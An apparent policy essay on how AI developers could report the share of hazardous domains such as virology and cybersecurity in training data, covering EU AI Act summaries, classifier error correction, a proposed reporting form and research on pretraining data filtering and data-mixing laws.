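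Anthropic published even less about Claude Opus 5. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists the text data as short and long texts, software code, synthetic text, prose in various languages, mathematical data, and the prompts and preference data used in reinforcement learning. Mathematics is the only academic subject on the list. Anthropic describes its private datasets as covering "diverse domains and content types" and writes that its crawler may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. Under other sources, it mentions physical texts it acquired but does not give their subjects.

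Anthropic does mention biology and cybersecurity when it discusses safety. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a report published alongside the models, the two have the same parameters. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners that defend critical software, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Because the models share parameters, they also share training data, so a regulator couldn't tell from even a perfect training summary which one had the extra safeguards. Anthropic describes that data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which would fit almost any large language model.

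Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all name Common Crawl in the summaries described here, but none states which edition it used. The archive publishes new editions regularly, and anyone can download them. If developers named the edition, an outsider could sort its pages by subject and estimate, for instance, how much virology the raw collection contained. That estimate would not give the domain share, because developers filter the pages and combine them with other data, but it would be a starting point that required them to disclose very little.

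### How researchers grade the summaries

The most systematic assessment of the summaries comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the template into 242 checks, called metrics. Some are basic, such as whether the developer gave its name, while others assess whether a description is complete or whether a non-expert could understand it.

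An evaluator gives each metric 1 point if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or inadequate. A second person checks the result. Each score is then multiplied by a weight for importance, and metrics that don't apply to a model are left out of the total. The scores feed into two grades:

- **Transparency** covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct.
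- **Usefulness** covers whether people can find the information, understand it and act on it.

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them took effect. They found four from smaller developers and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but didn't mention the AI Act.

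| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

The four high scores show that developers can fill in the template properly, at least if they are fairly open about their data or have little to report. Bria AI used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. SpeakLeash used an optional comment box to explain that its data drew on Polish and EU legal and administrative material. This is close to naming a subject domain, so developers can already volunteer such information on the existing form.

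The grades measure how well a document serves the purposes of the AI Act's summary, above all helping people enforce their rights, rather than its value for safety. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* lists all 242 metrics and their weights, and none of them concerns the proportions of different subjects or the presence of hazardous material. The highest weight, 25, goes to the metrics on the list of crawled websites, which matters to publishers looking for their own pages, while the metrics on the total amount of data have a weight of only 3. A developer that volunteered its domain shares might earn credit for "other relevant information" about the data, which has a weight of 6.

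The metrics sometimes conflict with what a safety regulator needs. One metric penalises developers for using the field on types of content to explain why they included that content. That makes sense if the aim is to keep marketing out of the form. But Microsoft's remark that its synthetic tasks support vulnerability discovery is such an explanation, and it is among the most useful parts of the document for someone looking for hazardous specialisation. For licensed data, the evaluators check only whether the developer correctly answered yes or no and ticked the right modality, so a developer loses no marks for not saying what the data is about.

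By December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had given both MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and MAI-Code-1-Flash a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+. All three entries for Claude Mythos models got a C and a D+, as did Claude Opus 5. Ten of the 64 graded summaries got at least a B+ on both measures, and none of the ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

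The evaluators' notes are more informative than the letter grades. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes its data only at a high level and names no dataset except Common Crawl. Anthropic's summary scored 90% for transparency about data processing but only 36% for public datasets and 35% for private ones. Developers' rules for crawlers and copyright are therefore easier to find out than what is in the data, which a regulator interested in dangerous capabilities needs to know.

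The scoring involves a good deal of judgement. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves and acknowledge that they had not yet tested the framework with rights holders, developers or regulators. They also generally assume that a developer's statements are correct unless something in the document contradicts them, so a good grade provides little assurance that the summary is true.

### The missing summaries

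Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached and after it began. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and believed 20 models lacked one. The lab considered most of the summaries neither detailed nor usable enough, and it found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the lab could find a summary.

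By 2 December the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries, including some from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, and judged that 46 models lacked one. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because a single summary can cover several models. The count of missing summaries also depends on the lab's preliminary view of which models need one, and on its ability to find the documents. They can be hard to find because there is no central register. OpenAI's summaries, for example, were on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the documentation for each model.

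One of the 46 is Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a Google model for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities. *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (Paganini, 2026) reported in July that Google built it on its general 3.5 Flash model. Google described the technology as "dual-use", meaning that it could help attackers as well as defenders, and considered it sensitive enough that it planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners. A report on training data ought to identify models like this one.

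Google may have an explanation for the missing summary. The legal duty applies only to models on the EU market, and a small pilot for selected partners might not count. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers "The Gemini 3 Pro family of models", and Google might also argue that this includes a cybersecurity version. But it last updated that document on 2 July, almost three weeks before it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. The lab objects to summaries that cover a whole family, because they can hide significant differences in how developers trained the individual models. Such differences are likely to matter most for a specialised version.

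TNW (2026) reported on 2 September that Google had replaced the 3.5 version with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Three months later, the lab still listed the old model's summary as missing, and the new model was on neither its list of published summaries nor its list of missing ones.

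## Defining a hazardous domain and measuring its share

A regulator would have to define the domains before developers could add domain shares to their summaries. The share of a model's training text that counts as "biology" is very different from the share that counts as "virology", and narrower categories are harder to measure.

### Choosing the categories

The broadest definition covers a whole subject, such as biology. People and software can recognise biology fairly easily, and the definition reveals nothing sensitive. But most biology is harmless, so the reported share could be the same for a model built for plant breeders and one built for virologists.

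Measuring the share of a dual-use subfield such as virology would distinguish those two models. Such subfields are much rarer in ordinary text, and their boundaries are unclear. A page about a vaccination campaign might count as virology, medicine or politics.

The narrowest option is restricted data, meaning datasets that a government or data provider has decided to control. Developers would only have to check whether they had used a listed dataset. However, this definition would miss a developer who gathered all their data from the open literature.

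In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, according to how much they expect each type to help a model acquire dangerous abilities. They would place no restrictions on BDL-0, which covers the vast majority of biological data, and would tighten controls with each level. For the most sensitive data, they favour secure computing environments, where approved researchers can analyse the data but can't take it away. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which introduces an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the restricted share at an estimated 1% of data.

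Bloomfield and colleagues designed the levels to control access to new data, but developers could also report the share of tokens at each level, which would give the finer breakdown that protein and DNA models need. The levels mostly classify laboratory data, not articles about it, so they are less helpful for language models.

The scheme assumes that the abilities a model gains from data are closely related to the information in that data. Bloomfield and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that needs testing, and accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well from large amounts of less sensitive data. They also define each level by what its data is "reasonably anticipated to enable", which two developers could easily interpret differently. They want policymakers and scientists to write technical documents that turn the levels into objective classifications.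 A reporting rule would need such documents just as much.

A form could combine the options by asking what share of the training data covers the broad subject, what share covers the subfield, and whether the developer used each restricted dataset.

### Labelling the documents

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so software has to do most of the sorting. Web text is too scattered to label by website, though that would take less work than labelling each page. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* reports that FineWeb, a large open dataset, draws on four million websites and that the top 10,000 supply only 28% of its pages.

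In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, a tool that labels each web page separately. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, such as "Academic Writing" and "Tutorial", and had large language models apply the definitions to sample pages. They then trained a much smaller model, with 140 million parameters, to predict the labels, first using a million pages labelled by a mid-sized model and then 80,000 labelled by a very large one. They ran this classifier over 200 billion tokens of web text.

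Labelling the training data takes little compute because the classifier is small. At two operations per classifier parameter for each token, labelling the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter example model would take roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the model's training compute.

Science and technology made up 4.1% of the corpus and health 6.5%. These categories are too broad for a safety regulator looking for a hazardous subfield. Biology shares a category with physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering, while medicine belongs to health, so virology pages could end up in either. Wettig and colleagues merged rare topics to keep the list short and give every category a reasonable presence. They suggest that future versions could split science into disciplines and give a page several labels. At present each page gets one label, for its most prominent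 topic, so a long page with a few paragraphs of virology may not count as science.

They also found that topic and format are nearly independent, so a reader can infer little about topics from the genre-like content types in the EU template.

On average, the classifier agreed with the very large language model about the topic of 93.5% of pages, and for its worst topic the figure was 87.1%. Wettig and colleagues counted only the 86% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, so these figures leave out the ambiguous pages, which are probably common at the edge of a dual-use subfield. A regulator would want error rates measured against experts' labels, with the difficult pages included.

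The timing of the measurement also matters, because developers usually filter web text for quality. One popular filter favours pages it scores as educational. It has no target for subjects, but it raised science and technology from 4.1% of the corpus to 15.8%. A developer who measured the share before filtering would have understated it almost fourfold.

Some open-model developers already sort their data by topic. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes dividing the model's web text into the 24 WebOrganizer topics. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, lists the number of tokens in each topic of another open corpus. Developers like these could report broad subjects with little extra work.

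### What developers publish now

Few developers publish such figures. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 language models or groups of models against criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring system for AI developers. Of these, 37 met the criterion for reporting the size of the pretraining data, but only three met the one for reporting its composition by domain. All three were among the 14 whose developers also released substantial training code and data resources, while the other 27 released little beyond the weights. The sample isn't representative and probably overstates how much the industry discloses, since nearly all the models needed a technical report to be included.

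Disclosure doesn't reliably improve over time. Meta named the sources for its first Llama model and gave the proportion of training data from each. For later versions, it gave broader descriptions or the proportions of general categories.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) is much more thorough. It describes Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion parameters, and lists every source with its size in tokens, the number of times the developers planned to repeat it, the resulting token count and its share of each training phase. It also lists sources that they considered and left out. The table shows their summary of the two largest phases.

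| Category | Main phase, about 20 trillion tokens | Second phase, about 6.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| Code | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Reasoning | 10.4% | 11.8% |
| Academic and wiki text | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| German | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Worked examples of following instructions | 3.5% | 8.5% |

Biology has no row of its own and is presumably spread over most of the others, so even this unusually open report doesn't give the share of a hazardous domain. Outsiders could find the share themselves, however, because about 99% of the mixture comes from sources they can obtain and classify. The rest is a commercially licensed archive of German newspapers and trade journals.

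*Manacá-1B* (2026), the report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, comes closer to giving a subject share. It lists the corpus as 24% legal text, 3% encyclopedic text and 73% general web text. The legal figure covers only one collection of legal and legislative documents. Some of the web pages must also be about law, so 24% is a minimum. Any developer who calculates domain shares by adding up specialised sources will undercount in the same way.

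### Correcting for classifier error

Suppose 0.1% of the documents in a corpus belong to a hazardous subfield. A classifier flags 90% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of all other documents (its false-positive rate). In a million documents, 1,000 belong to the subfield, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000. In total it flags 10,890 documents, or 1.089% of the corpus, which is almost eleven times the true share. About one flagged document in twelve belongs to the subfield.

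A developer who knows both error rates can work backwards. Call the true share s, the recall r, the false-positive rate p and the flagged rate f. Documents in the subfield add r × s to the flagged rate, and the others add p × (1 − s):

f = r × s + p × (1 − s)

Collecting the terms that contain s gives f = p + (r − p) × s. Subtracting p and dividing by (r − p) then gives the true share:

s = (f − p) ÷ (r − p)

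In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in much the same way for language models that grade other models' answers.

The formula is exact, but developers have to estimate the error rates. Almost all of the 1.089% is false alarms, so a small mistake about how many to subtract can be larger than the share that remains.

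| False-positive rate the developer assumes | Share the developer calculates |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.212% |
| 0.95% | 0.156% |
| 1.00% (correct) | 0.100% |
| 1.05% | 0.044% |
| 1.10% | −0.012% |

A mistake of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore double the reported share or make it negative. A negative share is meaningless, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out in its discussion of medical tests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a reporting rule that did the same would reward developers for assuming a slightly high false-positive rate. Mistakes about recall matter much less. Assuming a recall of 80% instead of 90% would raise the calculated share only from 0.1% to 0.113%.

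The developer can account for false alarms with less work by having experts check a random sample of the flagged documents to find what fraction belongs to the subfield. In the example, that fraction is about 8.3%. Multiplying it by the flagged rate and dividing by the recall again gives 0.1%. Provided the recall is right, checking 1,000 flagged documents would be enough to estimate the share to within about a fifth of its value, whereas measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough would take about a million harmless documents.

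Classifier errors don't matter much for a heavily specialised model. If 40% of the documents belong to the subfield, the same classifier flags 36.6%, which is close enough for most purposes without correction. A regulator could therefore detect a high concentration with a fairly crude classifier, but shouldn't rely on one to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

Error rates also vary from one corpus to another, but the correction assumes that they stay the same across everything the classifier labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* notes that its own use of the correction relies on this assumption. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless biology pages and 0.5% of other harmless pages. On a general corpus with 5% biology, its overall false-positive rate is about 1%. If a farming model's corpus is 20% biology and contains nothing hazardous, the classifier would flag about 2.4%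 of the pages. Correcting with the general rate of 1% would give a hazardous share of 1.6%, when the true share is zero. Developers should therefore measure the error rates on samples of their own data.

The correction above gives a share of documents, but a domain share is a fraction of tokens. If the documents in the subfield are research papers averaging 8,000 tokens and everything else averages 1,000, then 0.1% of the documents contain about 0.8% of the tokens. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a small open model, describes training software that converts between the two by dividing each source's token share by its average document length, which determines how often the software draws a document from that source. The error rates also have to use the same unit as the flagged rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents, had error rates in one unit and a flagged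 rate in another, and treats its corrected figure as only an order-of-magnitude illustration.

### Choosing the denominator

If a corpus has 10 trillion tokens and 10 billion belong to the domain, the domain makes up 0.1% of the corpus. If the developer trains on the domain's documents ten times and on everything else once, the domain accounts for 100 billion of the 10.09 trillion tokens used in training, or about 1%. Domain share here means the second figure, because it describes what happened in training. The number of distinct tokens is also worth reporting, because a model may learn less from ten passes over one document than from ten different documents.

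Repetition like this is normal. Droste and colleagues planned to use one collection of synthetic science and reasoning text five times in the main phase. With repeats counted, its share of the tokens they list for that phase rises from about 1.7% to 5.9%. They planned 8.4 passes over some German web text because good German text is scarce. Olmo 3's developers repeated individual documents, including several copies of the highest-quality ones in each topic, which a multiplier for each source wouldn't capture.

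Developers may also train on a different amount of data than they assembled. Soofi S's developers prepared about 23 trillion tokens for the main phase and used 20 trillion. The first figure is an estimate that mixed different ways of splitting text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, describes adjusting the mixture continuously during training, so no category had a single planned share. The simplest solution is for the training software to keep a running total of the tokens used from each category, which gives the same kind of figure however often the mixture changes.

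A domain can still make up a small share of all training data but a large share of one stage. German made up 7.2% of the data in the main phase of Soofi S and 15.3% in the second, or about 9% of the two combined. The gap can be much larger. If another developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens of general text and then on 500 billion tokens, 20% of them from a hazardous domain, that domain would make up less than 0.7% of the total.

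Data used late in training may also have more influence for its size. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model's parameters towards the end of training, and Droste and colleagues believe that their best data has the most effect at that point. Reporting each stage separately would reveal a concentration of the domain's data there. It would also help with models built on earlier ones, such as Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, whose new data is otherwise hard to see among the trillions of inherited tokens. Stages that didn't contribute to the released model shouldn't count. For example, the Soofi developers ran a stage of 300 billion tokens, saw no clear benefit and discarded the result.

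### Data that doesn't fit a token count

Even for text, tokens aren't a uniform unit, because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Reporting the text's size in bytes as well would make models easier to compare, but other kinds of data cause bigger problems.

**Code.** The subject of a program is often hard to identify. Network software may be equally useful to an administrator and an intruder, and WebOrganizer would put attack tools in the same topic as web design. Developers also use models to generate more training data from existing code. The sources for Soofi S include versions of existing programs that models have rewritten, reviewed, explained in dialogue or translated into other programming languages. A regulator would have to decide whether an explanation of a security flaw counts as code, cybersecurity or both.

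The number of tokens in an image depends on its resolution and the model's design, so the same photograph can count as far more tokens in one model than in another. A text classifier can classify an image only by its caption. It would be clearer to report the number of images in each category separately, as the EU template already does for images overall.

**Biological sequences.** A protein model may use one token for each amino acid, while a language model's tokenizer might split the same sequence differently. A classifier trained on web pages cannot reliably recognise which organism a sequence came from. Scientific databases usually record the organism, so developers can often sort sequences by label instead. That should be more accurate than classifying text, as long as developers keep the labels with the data.

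**Synthetic data.** Classifiers can label synthetic text by subject, but the amount of text may greatly overstate the variety of information in it. Droste and colleagues used part of a dataset called SYNTH, whose creators expanded 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles into more than 41 billion words, or about 700,000 words per article. A developer who did the same with virology papers could truthfully report that they trained the model on every document only once. Developers should therefore report on the form how much of each domain is synthetic and, where possible, how much original text it came from.

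In reinforcement learning, a model might make 64 attempts at a task with a 200-token description and write 10,000 tokens each time, generating 640,000 in total. The developer could count 200 tokens or 640,000, and neither is obviously right. Adding the larger figure to the pretraining total would also treat a token the model generated while practising as equivalent to a token from a textbook. It would be better to report the number of tasks in each category, the number of attempts and the number of tokens generated separately.

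Before the Commission wrote its template, Hugging Face warned that a single format for every kind of data could obscure the details that matter most for each. For domain shares, this suggests using the same subject categories for every kind of data but different units of measurement.

### A minimal reporting form

*Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) already included some of the necessary fields. It asked developers for the total number of tokens, how they split the text into tokens, and each dataset's percentage of the total and purpose in training. It also asked for estimated proportions of "relevant categories" where feasible, though its examples were linguistic and regional diversity, not hazardous subjects.

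The suggested form below adds the information a safety regulator would need. A developer would fill it in once for each category and training stage.

| Field | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Category | The broad subject or dual-use subfield, with the version of the official definition; for restricted datasets, yes or no |
| Classifier | Its name and version, and whether it labels documents or shorter passages |
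| Error rates | Recall and false-positive rate on a sample of the developer's own data, with the size of the sample and who labelled it |
| Tokens seen | Distinct domain tokens, domain tokens with repeats, and all tokens seen in the stage, with the tokenizer used |
| Domain share | The corrected share of tokens seen, with a confidence interval |
| Training stage | Pretraining, continued pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and whether the developer inherited the stage from an earlier model |
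| Other units | Images, biological sequences, or reinforcement-learning tasks and attempts, where these apply |

The confidence interval, a range that allows for sampling error, should account for uncertainty in both the error rates and the flagged rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating one. For the 10-trillion-token corpus above, the developer would enter 10 billion distinct domain tokens, 100 billion counting repeats, 10.09 trillion tokens in total and a share of 0.99%. If the interval ran from 0.2% to 1.8%, the regulator would know that the second decimal place of the share means little.

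## What a domain share predicts about dangerous capability

Even when a developer reports a domain's share accurately, a regulator still needs to know whether a model with a lot of virology in its training data is any better at dangerous virology. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train several models with the same compute and change only the data. Nearly all of these experiments remove a domain instead of adding more of it, so they can show that a domain's data matters but show less about how much skill a model gains when the share rises from 1% to 40%.

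### Removing a domain

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a compute threshold would treat them alike. One model trained on the full dataset. For the others, the researchers replaced documents related to biological threats with an equal amount of other text.

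Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. This is much more than the true share of hazardous text, because the researchers preferred losing harmless biology to missing something hazardous. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which kept nearly half of them.

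The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, used as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did about as well as chance on it. The filtered models were no worse at common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

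Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, again keeping the amount of training data equal. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Performance on prose, coding and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model knew so little of the hazardous material that its score had little room to fall, and the result is hard to extend to a model that knows a lot.

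Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in tests but badly in use. Their most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on documents that a language model had written for the test. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the filter slightly increased the model's score on the weapons questions. This is one more reason to measure a classifier's error rates on the developer's own data.

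Rathi and Radford (2026) report the strongest effect in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous domain and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In some runs they removed whole medical documents, and in others only the medical words and passages, wherever these occurred. To predict medical text as badly as the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the compute in the case of document filtering and less than a 7,000th in the case of token filtering.

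Two models with the same FLOP count can therefore differ in one domain as much as if one had been trained with thousands of times more compute. The gap grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They showed no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine, though token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

The difference between the two filters suggests that much of the medical knowledge came from passages inside documents that weren't mainly about medicine. A tool like WebOrganizer, which gives each page a single topic, would count none of those passages as medical. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. The two filters used separate classifiers, so scattered passages may not explain the whole difference, but they are a good reason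 to measure domain shares by passage where developers have the resources.

### How much the model can get back

A filtered model can still use knowledge it lacks if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. This supports Gupta and colleagues' warning about users who supply missing documents. A model with web search could find the documents itself.

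Filtering also does little about tendencies, such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that tendencies survive because they don't require precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents that filtering can remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It adds that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data produces particular capabilities.

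Anyone who can download a filtered model can also train it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues emphasise that their models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing that filter would cost under $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but think good data may be the real obstacle, since the creators of WMDP spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

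The table compares the amounts in three studies. *DETER* (2026) tests a way of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining and compares it with ordinary filtering. The shares and the protein model's token count are calculated from other figures in the studies.

| Study | Filtered model | Ability tested | Domain tokens in later training | Fraction of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
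| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | Answering biology questions | Up to 305 million | 0.06% |
| *DETER* | Language model, 1 billion parameters | Predicting medical papers | 100,000 | 0.0005% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | Predicting viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.2% to 0.4% |

The *DETER* figure is surprisingly small, since 100,000 tokens is about a dozen research papers. It probably overstates how easily medical knowledge returns, because a model can get better at predicting papers by picking up their style and layout without learning much medicine. Even so, all three amounts are tiny fractions of the original training data, which strengthens the case for reporting each stage separately.

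### Predicting loss from the mixture

Developers have a commercial reason to know how the data mixture affects a model, and they have looked for formulas that predict it. The best-known comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*. With three domains, the loss on the first one is:

L₁ = c₁ + k₁ × exp(t₁₁r₁ + t₁₂r₂ + t₁₃r₃)

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three domain shares, and "exp" is the exponential function. The constant c₁ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k₁ sets the size of the part that can change. Each t measures how much one domain's data helps (negative t) or hinders (positive t) learning in domain 1. The other two domains have their own equations. Researchers find the constants by training small models on various mixtures and fitting the curve to the results.

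Suppose that only virology data affects the loss on virology, with c = 1.5, k = 2 and t = −4. These values are invented, but they show the shape of the curve.

| Virology share | Predicted loss on virology |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.50 |
| 0.1% | 3.49 |
| 1% | 3.42 |
| 10% | 2.84 |
| 40% | 1.90 |

Ye and colleagues tested the formula on mixtures of code, books and web pages. They fitted it to 24 mixtures and used it to predict the losses for eight others. For code, the average error was 0.04, compared with 0.88 for a naive guess. They then used the method to choose a mixture for a one-billion-parameter model, which performed about as well as a model trained for 48% more steps on the standard mixture.

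They also estimated how much training on each of five broad kinds of text, such as academic writing and dialogue, improved performance on the others. Most kinds had little effect on one another, and a model's performance on each depended mainly on how much of that kind it had seen. This gives some support for inferring skill from domain shares. But virology is much closer to the rest of biology than dialogue is to academic writing, so a model could probably learn some virology from related subjects.

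The formula has three problems as a safety rule. It holds only for a fixed model size and a fixed amount of data, so a regulator couldn't apply the constants from one developer's model to another's. Ye and colleagues also varied the shares in large steps, 12.5 percentage points in the test with three domains, so their results provide little evidence about shares between 0.1% and 1%, where many hazardous subfields probably lie. And the formula predicts loss, which is only loosely related to whether someone could use the model to cause harm.

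Later researchers have found the formula useful but incomplete. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, examined several methods for choosing mixtures and found that they often set the constants inaccurately, which made their results inconsistent. Chen and Hu's team proposed a method that re-estimates the constants throughout training. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that the formula needs an additional term to extrapolate to larger models. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that some other methods avoid this problem by assuming that the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one.

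*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares several laws by using each to choose data mixtures and training new models on them. In all four settings, models trained on mixtures chosen with the researchers' own law predicted unseen text better than models trained on mixtures chosen with the exponential formula or three other methods. The researchers attribute part of a mixture's effect to competition between domains for a model's limited capacity, which can also make a model ignore a domain almost entirely.

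### Sudden jumps in knowledge

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns twice as much when a domain's share doubles. They invented biographies of imaginary people, giving each person a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They trained models on a mix of these biographies and ordinary web text, then counted how many facts each model could complete correctly. The facts were random, so a model could only know them by memorising them.

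A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of its training data, and it improved steadily only above 30%. A larger model, with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies to learn, had near-zero accuracy up to a 30% share and 80% accuracy at a 40% share. Similar jumps occurred in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. When the researchers held the share constant and increased the model's size, knowledge also appeared suddenly.

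More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers trained the smallest of these models on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times, but the model's accuracy stayed near zero.

They explain this as a packing problem. A model has limited room, and training pushes it to store whatever reduces its average loss the most. Let M be the model's capacity and r the share of biographies. In a simplified version of their argument, using one more unit of capacity for biographies reduces the average loss by r × b. The constant b is larger when there are fewer biographies, because each one comes up more often. The loss on web text falls with capacity as A × M^(−α), where A and α are constants, so one more unit of capacity for web text saves (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1). The model should start storing biographies when:

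r × b > (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1)

When r is small, 1 − r is close to one, and the threshold is roughly (αA ÷ b) × M^(−α−1). The threshold falls as models grow because bigger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text and have room for rarer material. If α were 0.3, a model ten times as large would have a threshold about one-twentieth as high. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the threshold follows this kind of curve for both the invented biographies and real facts from Wikipedia.

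This fits Hooker's point that models learn rare material late. A share too low for a small model to learn from can be enough for a large one, so a regulator needs to know the model's size to interpret the share. A developer can also cross the threshold without raising the share. Gu and colleagues got models to memorise many more biographies both by discarding some at random and by rewriting the facts more compactly. A developer could similarly get a model to learn more virology by selecting the most useful papers and condensing them.

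The thresholds of 30% and 40% shouldn't be applied to real subjects, because random birth dates are about the hardest thing for a model to compress, whereas a fact about viruses often follows partly from other biology. The general pattern probably does apply, at least to isolated facts. Gu and colleagues also saw a jump when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line, which requires a little reasoning.

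### Domain share and domain tokens

A share can also mislead because the total number of training tokens varies enormously between models. If 0.1% of a general model's 30 trillion training tokens are virology, it is trained on 30 billion tokens of virology. A specialist model trained only on 20 billion tokens of virology has a share of 100%, which is 1,000 times as large, but it is trained on a third less virology. Ranking the two by share puts the specialist first, while ranking them by domain tokens, the absolute number of tokens from the domain, puts the general model first.

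The general model was also trained on chemistry, statistics, laboratory manuals and a vast amount of ordinary prose. It can probably understand a vague question, plan an experiment and explain the result, while a model trained only on virology papers might do all of these badly. The 0.1% share is therefore not a good reason to feel reassured about what the general model could help someone do.

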